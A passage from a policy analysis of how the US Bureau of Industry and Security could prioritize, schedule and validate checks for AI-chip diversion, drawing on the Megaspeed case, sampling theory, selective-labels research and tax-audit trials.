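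These accounts conflict partly because nobody has published what each visit counted. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia Imports Far Exceed Usage Data, Stoking China Diversion Concerns* retells a December 2025 report that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in Megaspeed's data centers. An Nvidia official said that Nvidia had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the stored chips accounted for the rest of the imports. According to the same report, another batch of chips arrived in November 2025, about five months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Those chips could have been sold earlier and delivered late, or come through another seller.

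Megaspeed's connection to the Blackwell chips at the Shanghai site linked to Alice Huang is also unclear. The Chinese firm Shuoyao pledged a rack of them as security for a $14 million loan, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation."

Congress has also taken up the case. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a closed-door House interview on 1 December that lasted nearly 12 hours. Lawmakers said afterwards that he had repeatedly claimed not to know things, including whether Megaspeed was funneling chips to China (The Business Times, *US lawmakers say Nvidia’s Jensen Huang was evasive after denying sharing secrets*, 2026). At a Senate Banking Committee hearing two days later, he denied that Megaspeed had diverted chips but admitted that there had been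 "leakages" of Nvidia chips to China (Toh, *Singapore Highlighted in US Senate Grilling of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

Jensen Huang has also acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Nvidia says it has no reason to believe the relationship compromised its secrets or national security. The relationship matters for triage only as a conflict of interest, in addition to the commercial one that every supplier has.

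Even if investigators clear Megaspeed, the case is a good reason not to accept a supplier's approval as vetting. It is weaker evidence against a government program, which would have had to examine the company's Chinese origins, its changes of owner and the servers still in crates. But a crude government program could have made the same mistake, because a formula could easily have rewarded Megaspeed's real data centers, large orders and record of visits. Commerce noticed the suspicious activity because it was still watching the company.

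### How many checks a trusted site should get

*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (William Press, PNAS, 2009) works out how to divide checks among people of different risk. Press's model has one offender in a large population, and checkpoints can examine only a small fraction of those who pass, as *To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?* explains. Screeners know everyone's true risk but don't remember whom they have already cleared.

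Let *p* be the probability that a particular person is the offender, and *q* the chance that any given check falls on that person. If that person is the offender, it takes 1/*q* checks on average to catch them. The expected number of checks is therefore

sum of *p* / *q* over the whole population.

With *N* people and equal checks, *q* is 1/*N* and the sum is *N*. If checks rise in proportion to risk, known as strong profiling, *q* equals *p*, every term is 1, and the sum is again *N*. Strong profiling is therefore no better than random selection. According to the abstract quoted in *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (Schneier, 2010), it wastes resources on "repeated screening" of innocent people in the high-risk group. The sum is smallest when *q* is proportional to the square root of *p*, so someone nine times as likely to be the offender should get three times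 the checks, and someone 100 times as likely should get ten times.

The next table applies this to an invented set of 1,000 data centers, of which 900 are vetted and one is diverting chips. In this example, BIS believes that each unvetted site is 100 times riskier than a vetted one. The last column shows the results if unvetted sites are actually only 10 times riskier.

| How BIS divides its checks (illustration) | Average checks needed if BIS is right | If unvetted sites are only 10 times riskier |
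|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to believed risk | 1,000 | about 5,200 |
| By the square root of believed risk | about 330 | 1,000 |
| Down a list, unvetted sites first, no repeats | about 90 | about 290 |

The last row drops Press's assumption about memory because data centers have addresses, and BIS can keep a list of the ones it has visited. Farms are a closer comparison than airport passengers. *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance* found that, after an animal epidemic, a 95% chance of detecting any remaining infection took 184 visits if inspectors went to the riskiest farms first and 945 if they chose farms at random. Targeting still did better than random selection in the study when the researchers knew the risk status of only 20% of farms.

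But a data center that passes a check today could ship its chips out next week, so it should eventually return to the list. Suppose diversion starts at a site an average of *r* times a year and BIS visits at random an average of *f* times a year. Each diversion then goes unnoticed for an average of 1/*f* years, and the total unnoticed time to minimize is the sum of *r* / *f* over all sites. This sum has the same form as Press's, so visits should again rise with the square root of *r*, though for a different reason. If harm also grows in proportion to the number of chips, *n*, visits should rise with the square root of *r* × *n*.

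Under this formula, a vetted site with a sixth of the risk but 24 times the chips of an unvetted one should get twice as many routine visits. The formula assumes that the operator can't predict the visits and that earlier discovery limits the harm. If a smuggler can empty a hall in three weeks, inspectors who visit every six months will usually discover the loss only after the chips are gone.

Press's model also leaves out offenders who change groups to avoid checks, as a smuggler could by buying a vetted company. That is another reason never to let any group's checks fall to zero. None of this applies once a chip has raised an alert, because BIS has evidence about a particular site and can rank it by expected loss.

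### Terms for a lower priority

Vetted data centers should get lower priority only for small anomalies. At a 0.17% probability and the illustrative $30,000 per chip, each missing chip at a vetted site represents an expected loss of about $50. A $2,000 video check is therefore worthwhile once about 40 chips are missing, and a $200,000 inspection once about 4,000 are. Below 40, an automatic recheck would be enough. BIS should apply these limits to the owner's running total of missing chips, because an owner that lost 30 chips a week would otherwise never reach 40.

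Strong evidence should override vetted status. If a chip licensed for a vetted site replied quickly from the wrong country, applying the likelihood ratio of 99 from case C would raise the probability of diversion from 0.17% to about 14%. That is nearly twice the 7.7% threshold for holding the owner's next shipment.

The status should also expire. CBP has to revalidate its trusted traders at least every four years, but that is too long for this market, since Megaspeed had billions of dollars' worth of imports within about two years of its founding. An annual renewal could include a new count of running chips and a new search of the company's owners. Between renewals, a change of owner, a move, a jump in orders or a new group of major customers should return the operator to normal priority until BIS has reviewed the change. Operators would have to report these changes themselves, so BIS should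 also check company registers and make concealment a ground for removal.

Removing a company from the VEU program can take months. On 2 September 2025, the Federal Register published the decision to drop the Chinese subsidiaries of Intel, Samsung and SK hynix, and it took effect on 31 December, according to FR Tracker (Federal Register, 2025). Four months' notice is reasonable for a chip factory that must apply for new licenses. But an operator that loses only its lower priority in the alert queue has to answer a few more questions, so BIS could suspend that benefit the same day. Keeping the license and queue benefits separate would also prevent one mistaken approval from removing two checks.

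### New firms and firms from other countries

New companies are at a disadvantage because they have no record. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule for chip factories and packagers, treats newer customers as a possible heightened diversion risk. The data center guidelines are more lenient and accept either a "demonstrated track record" or a "credible plan." That lets an honest startup apply, but writing a plan is much easier than faking a record. One answer is to give new operators provisional status. Their alerts could start at normal priority and move down the queue after, say, six months in which their chips replied from the approved hall and an inspector chose some of them to test. Neoclouds that have to run Nvidia's tracking tool would already be producing some of this evidence.

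Companies outside favored countries face a harder problem because they can't meet some of the requirements themselves. A Malaysian operator can't obtain VEU status if its government won't give the assurances the U.S. government wants. Under the November rule, it needs a license for chips that a nearby American competitor can receive with a report. A country's standing can also change for political reasons, even if its companies' conduct doesn't. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced eased controls for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, four months before it singled out the five new countries.

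BIS can make its own alert queue fairer, whatever the licensing rules are. It could give lower priority to any operator that passes the same site tests, regardless of where its parent company is based. It should also avoid treating a company as a suspect because it lacks vetted status. In the invented figures above, sites without the status account for 95% of real diversions and 70% of innocent alerts. Lacking it therefore multiplies the odds of diversion by 1.36, which raises a 1% probability to less than 1.4%. If a company could not have qualified because of its government, BIS should use a ratio of 1, which leaves the probability unchanged.

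Small organizations may not be able to afford vetting. A university with 64 chips can't justify the cost of security staff and reporting, which a large cloud company spreads over 20,000 chips. For a site that size, BIS could accept one live test of the machines and a named contact who answers questions, and keep the case low in the queue because it involves few chips.

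## How can a score be tested when few diversions are confirmed?

BIS will learn whether an alert reflected a real diversion only if someone investigates it. Investigators tend to open the cases that already look suspicious, so a list of confirmed diversions is partly a record of where they looked. A score trained on that list would reproduce investigators' past suspicions, and testing it against the same list would make it look accurate.

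### Outcomes nobody sees

A label is the recorded outcome of a case, such as "diversion" or "innocent". Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which named the problem, uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would skip a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Medicine has long had the same problem, called verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Doctors give the definitive test to only some patients, so a study of those patients can misjudge how well a diagnostic method works on everyone else.

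D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small-loans company that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. The company could tell from repayment records who was right when an officer had made a loan that the system would have refused, but it had no such records when an officer had refused a loan that the system would have made.

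The same gap would affect chip alerts. Suppose analysts fully reviewed 100 of last year's cases and found 10 diversions. A new score would also have picked 100 cases. The analysts had reviewed 60 of these and found 8 diversions. Nobody reviewed the other 40, so the score's precision is somewhere between 8%, if none of them were diversions, and 48%, if all were. The analysts' precision was 10%, so the score could be slightly less precise than the analysts or almost five times as precise.

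Statisticians can narrow such a range by giving extra weight to reviewed cases that resemble the unreviewed ones. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), this gives an exact answer only if the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of cases and their outcomes, and every kind of case had some chance of review. Neither condition is likely to hold at BIS, where an agent might open a case because of a tip that the score doesn't use, and agents may never review some kinds of buyer. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that the standard corrections often fail even when nothing is missing from the records.

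### Confirmed diversions and unknowns

Positive-unlabeled learning trains a model on a few confirmed positives and many cases that could be positive or negative. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of diabetes, which often goes undiagnosed, so a patient with no diagnosis may or may not have it. Similarly, an alert that nobody reviewed may or may not point to a real diversion.

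The simplest methods assume that every real positive has the same chance, *c*, of confirmation. In that case,

chance of confirmed diversion = *c* × chance of diversion.

If *c*, the share of diversions that are confirmed, is 25%, a case with a 5% chance of becoming a confirmed diversion has a 20% chance of being a diversion. BIS wouldn't need to know *c* to rank cases, because dividing every figure by the same number doesn't change the order.

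The assumption that confirmed diversions are a random sample of all diversions is almost certainly false for chips. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that confirmed examples are often the easiest to find or the most obvious. If investigators confirm 50% of diversions through American front companies but only 5% of those between two foreign firms, an American case with a 10% chance of diversion has a 5% chance of becoming a confirmed diversion, while a foreign case with a 20% chance of diversion has only a 1% chance. A model trained on confirmed diversions would rank the American case far above the foreign one, although the foreign one is twice as likely to be a diversion.

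Confirmed diversions can provide an estimate of recall, if they are typical, but not of the false-alarm rate, because that requires known innocent cases. Bekker and Davis describe a partial way around this. With the base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f* used earlier,

share of cases flagged = *b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*.

The base rate is the same whichever score BIS uses, so if two scores have the same recall, the one that flags fewer cases has the lower false-alarm rate. For example, if two scores both catch 8 of 10 known diversions, but one flags 500 cases and the other 2,000, BIS should prefer the first, provided the 10 are typical of all diversions.

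BIS would have some known innocent cases, because a chip that later sends a valid reply from its approved site was probably there all along. Ordinary training methods can use such cases, and Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) say in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* that these cases can greatly improve a model. But most of them would be network faults, the easiest innocent alerts to recognize. A score trained on them could separate cut cables from smuggling and still be useless for comparing two buyers whose chips both stay silent.

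Wang and colleagues also found that developers had tuned many positive-unlabeled methods on known negatives, which a real user would not have. In the paper's own comparison, no method performed best on every dataset, and some of the early, simple ones did well. BIS should therefore ask vendors of such models which data they used for tuning.

### What estimates of total smuggling can check

Nobody has counted the diversions that investigators missed, but two research groups have modeled them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It simulates two routes that smugglers could use to move thousands of chips. In one, shell companies buy small batches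 from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud provider as a front, which buys in bulk and diverts part of its stock. The simulation draws the number of fronts and the size of their orders at random from ranges based on known cases.

Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling in 2024 and 2025 in two ways. First, it added up the alleged diversions, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and reduced that figure to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived. It then scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling, using a detection rate with a median of about 25%. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and added a share for buyers who bypass dealers.

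| Epoch AI's estimate, 2024–25 | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From alleged diversions (H100-equivalents) | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From dealers in China (H100-equivalents) | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined (H100-equivalents) | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Combined (number of chips) | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.1 million |

The last median is close to the earlier figure of over 450,000 chips. The first range is wide mainly because of the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts at 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note. At 10%, each known smuggled chip represents ten in total, and at 80% it represents 1.25. The median detection rate of 25% is based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, not on measurements of chip smuggling. The dealer range is wider still because it multiplies two uncertain numbers, the count of dealers and the sales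 of each. Epoch AI based part of its dealer estimate on CNAS's model, so the agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than it seems.

Knowing the exact number of diversions would not be enough to validate a score for individual alerts. Suppose one of ten cases is a diversion. One score gives every case a 10% probability, a second gives 100% to the diverted case and 0% to the rest, and a third gives 100% to a wrong case and 0% to the rest. All three predict one diversion in total, but only the second would help an analyst find it. BIS could use estimates of the total to choose a prior, but not to check whether a score ranks the cases correctly.

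### How little ten cases prove

Suppose a score flags 8 of 10 known diversions. Its measured recall is 80%, but with only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. A score with a true recall of 44% would catch 8 or more of the 10 about one time in 40, and a score with a true recall of 97% would catch 8 or fewer about as rarely.

If a score caught 80 out of 100 diversions, the range would narrow to between 71% and 87%. But that test would need 100 separate diversions, many times the number of publicly known schemes. The range also assumes that the diversions are a random sample, and prosecuted cases are not.

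Random checks of low-scored cases can find diversions that the score misses. Suppose BIS investigates 300 of these cases, chosen at random, and finds no diversions. If 1% of low-scored cases were diversions, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so a rate of 1% is still just about plausible. In general, if *n* random checks find no diversions, the rate could still be as high as about 3 / *n*.

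The earlier examples used 1% as the prior for an average alert, so 300 clean checks would barely show that low-scored cases were safer than average. Suppose BIS receives 10,000 cases in a year, reviews the 500 with the highest scores, and finds 50 diversions. If 1% of the other 9,500 were diversions, BIS would have missed 95, and the score's recall would be 50 out of 145, or 34%. BIS would need about 3,000 clean checks to show that the rate was below 0.1%.

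The checks also have to find diversions reliably. If each check caught only half of real diversions, the diversion rate could still be as high as about 2% after 300 clean results.

At the 10 random cases a month suggested earlier, 300 checks would take two and a half years. On-site inspections at the invented price of $200,000 each would cost $60 million, about half of BIS's enforcement budget for 2026. Video checks at $2,000 each would cost $600,000, so BIS could use live video for most of the sample. It could then send inspectors to a random few of the same sites to see how often the video checks were wrong.

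### Testing on cases the score has not seen

The seven warning signs listed earlier came from six prosecuted American cases. A score that gave points for those signs would probably rank all six highly, but this would only show that the score fits the cases its signs came from. A fair test needs cases that were not used to choose the signs or their weights.

With so few confirmed schemes, BIS could build the score several times, leaving out a different smuggling network each time, and check whether each version flags the network it left out. It must leave out the whole network because, if the 41 purchases in the Singapore server case were split at random between training and testing, the model could do well on the test just by recognizing the seller. The two prosecutions from Operation Gatekeeper should stay together for the same reason.

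BIS should also test the score on cases from later years than those used to build it, because in practice the score has to predict future cases. For example, BIS could build a score on cases through 2024 and test it on cases from 2025, using only the records that existed on the day of each alert. Including a company's later addition to the Entity List would make the test far too easy.

Holding back a known case to test the score is less convincing when experts set the weights by hand, because they can't forget a case they have read about. It would be better to record the weights with a date and test the score on cases that come to light later. The EarthMade arrest, which prosecutors announced in October 2026, would have been a clean test of any score that BIS had fixed in September. One such case proves little, but ten over a few years would be real evidence.

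### Comparing the score with investigators

Before analysts rely on a score, BIS could run it for some months without showing them the results, a practice engineers call shadow running. Suppose the analysts and the score each choose eight cases a week for full review, and five are the same. BIS already learns the outcomes of the analysts' eight cases, so it needs only three extra reviews, of the cases that only the score chose. The five shared cases add equally to both totals, so the comparison depends on the other three on each side. After a year, BIS would have 156 cases chosen only by the analysts to compare with 156 chosen only by the score.

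A randomized trial would show whether the score helps the people using it. BIS could randomly assign incoming cases to analysts who see the score or to analysts who don't. According to D'Amour, Ben-Michael and colleagues showed in 2025 that such a trial can measure the difference in accuracy between the two groups exactly, even though many outcomes stay hidden. It can only give a range for how accurate the software would be on its own. The result depends on the score affecting an outcome only through the analyst's decision, so nobody should tell a buyer its score.

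A large trial in Senegal is a good reason not to skip this step. In the trial, described in a World Bank working paper by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, tax inspectors chose half of the country's annual audits and a transparent risk score chose the other half. The audits chosen by the score found 47% less tax evasion and were less cost-effective. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry them out, which probably explains part of the gap. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning model would have detected only moderately more evasion. This is evidence against assuming that the points system recommended for BIS would beat its investigators, who may know things about a reseller that no database contains.

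When the US tax agency, the IRS, tested an AI model for choosing individual tax returns to audit, two measures of the model's performance disagreed. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), an audit by the Treasury inspector general for tax (TIGTA), reports that the model would bring in more tax per hour of work but also lead to more audits that changed nothing. Managers had not decided whether to use the model at the time of TIGTA's audit. A chip score that ranked cases by expected loss could easily recover more chips but also send inspectors to more innocent sites. BIS should decide before the trial how many innocent visits it would accept for each recovered chip.

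### What tax audits show about random checks

Tax agencies have extensively tested combining random and targeted checks. The IRS audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year, separately from its audits of suspected underpayment. It uses the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train its long-standing risk score. Because these returns are chosen at random, the score isn't based on past suspicions, but random audits also burden honest taxpayers.

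Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to see whether one audit program could both find underpaid tax and estimate the average underpayment. They replayed random audits from 2006 to 2014, letting each method choose 600 returns a year out of more than 10,000. Audit results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice. The researchers then compared each method's estimate of average underpayment with the true figure.

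| How the method chose audits | Unpaid tax found | Average error in the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that changed almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest, some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| By risk group, every group included | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

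Choosing only the highest predictions found the most money but gave a badly skewed estimate. Choosing 10% at random reduced that error by a factor of more than 2.5 with little loss of revenue, since the revenue differences between the last three methods were within the margin of error.

The last method groups returns by predicted risk and audits more of the riskier groups, but gives every return some chance of selection. Each result is then weighted by the inverse of that chance. For chips, if BIS checked one in 5 high-risk cases and one in 100 low-risk cases, each diversion it found would count as 5 in the high-risk group and 100 in the low-risk group. The estimate is right on average, but a single diversion found among the low-risk cases can change it a lot, which is why the results varied so much between runs.

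BIS's estimates from random chip checks would vary even more than those from random tax audits. Almost half of the tax audits found at least $200 of underpayment, while most chip checks would find nothing, so BIS might need years of random checks to estimate how common diversion is.

TIGTA found that the IRS had tested its newer AI models with random samples and old audit results before using them, but had no adequate process for checking them afterwards and could not readily show that they were improving its audits. The IRS agreed to set up such checks, subject to staffing. A March 2026 GAO audit found that the IRS's list of AI tools was incomplete and did not always identify how the tools would benefit the agency, which makes it hard to test whether they do.

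### Planted cases, expert rankings and the top of the list

The invented cases suggested earlier for keeping analysts alert could also test the score. A team could write 100 fictional diversions, with invoices, company records and location data, and add them to the queue. Catching 80 would give a narrow 95% confidence interval for the detection rate, 71% to 87%, but the estimate would apply only to schemes the team had thought of. A more realistic test would be to move a few real chips between two approved sites, with the owner's consent and without telling the analysts, and see whether the resulting alert reached the top of the list.

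Expert rankings are another substitute for missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can prevent anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered. It tests predictions against actual outcomes where these are known and against doctors' judgments, treated as imperfect guesses, where they are not. BIS could similarly ask three investigators to rank 60 old cases separately, without seeing the score. If the investigators disagree about a case, a mismatch with the score is weak evidence of a problem. If all three put a case near the top and the score puts it near the bottom, the score probably omits a sign that they noticed. But investigators who learned from the same prosecutions may overlook the same signs, so agreement with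 them would not show that the score is right.

Precision among the top cases is the easiest figure to measure, because analysts review those cases anyway. If 4 of the top 50 turn out to be diversions, the precision is 8%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. BIS should report precision next to the rate among randomly chosen cases, since 8% is good if the random rate is 0.5% and poor if it is 6%. Precision doesn't measure recall, and it can fall simply because smuggling declines.

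Slow investigations complicate all these measures. TIGTA notes that the IRS's corporate audits took more than a year on average, so their results arrived too late for quick corrections. BIS could record interim findings, such as an empty hall or a forged invoice, and label unresolved cases "not yet known" rather than "innocent".

### When smugglers adapt

Smugglers can learn from each indictment which mistakes to avoid. After the Florida case, a smuggler is less likely to buy chips through a real estate company and could take over an old computer business with a clean record. A score can therefore become less accurate even if no one changes it, because the relationship between the evidence and the outcome has changed. This is called model drift. GAO guidance quoted by TIGTA advises agencies to decide in advance how much drift they will accept and to retest their models after major legal changes.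 The November 2026 licensing rule was a major legal change for chips.

BIS could spot some drift quickly because innocent alerts are plentiful. In the earlier illustration, new buyers appear in 30% of diversions and 10% of innocent alerts, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the licensing rule led honest companies to set up more subsidiaries, and the share among innocent alerts rose to 25%, the ratio would fall to 1.2. BIS could detect this within weeks from a few hundred innocent cases. If smugglers instead stopped using new companies, BIS might need years of confirmed diversions to notice.

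Similar arithmetic can help decide when to retire a rule. With a 1% prior, about 3% of the cases flagged by a rule with a ratio of 3 should be diversions. Even if that ratio is correct, there is more than a one-in-five chance that 50 flagged cases would all be innocent, so BIS should keep the rule after that result. The chance falls to about 5% for 100 cases, and if all of those were innocent, BIS would have good reason to cut the rule's weight.

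A rule can also stop finding diversions because it deters them. If smugglers avoid shell companies because of a rule, dropping it would encourage them to use shell companies again. BIS could set an unproductive rule's points to zero instead of deleting it and keep recording the sign, which takes almost no effort. It could then restore the points if random checks found smugglers using the old method again. A narrow rule such as the one for "SANDKYAN" flags so few innocent shipments that BIS could leave it in place indefinitely.
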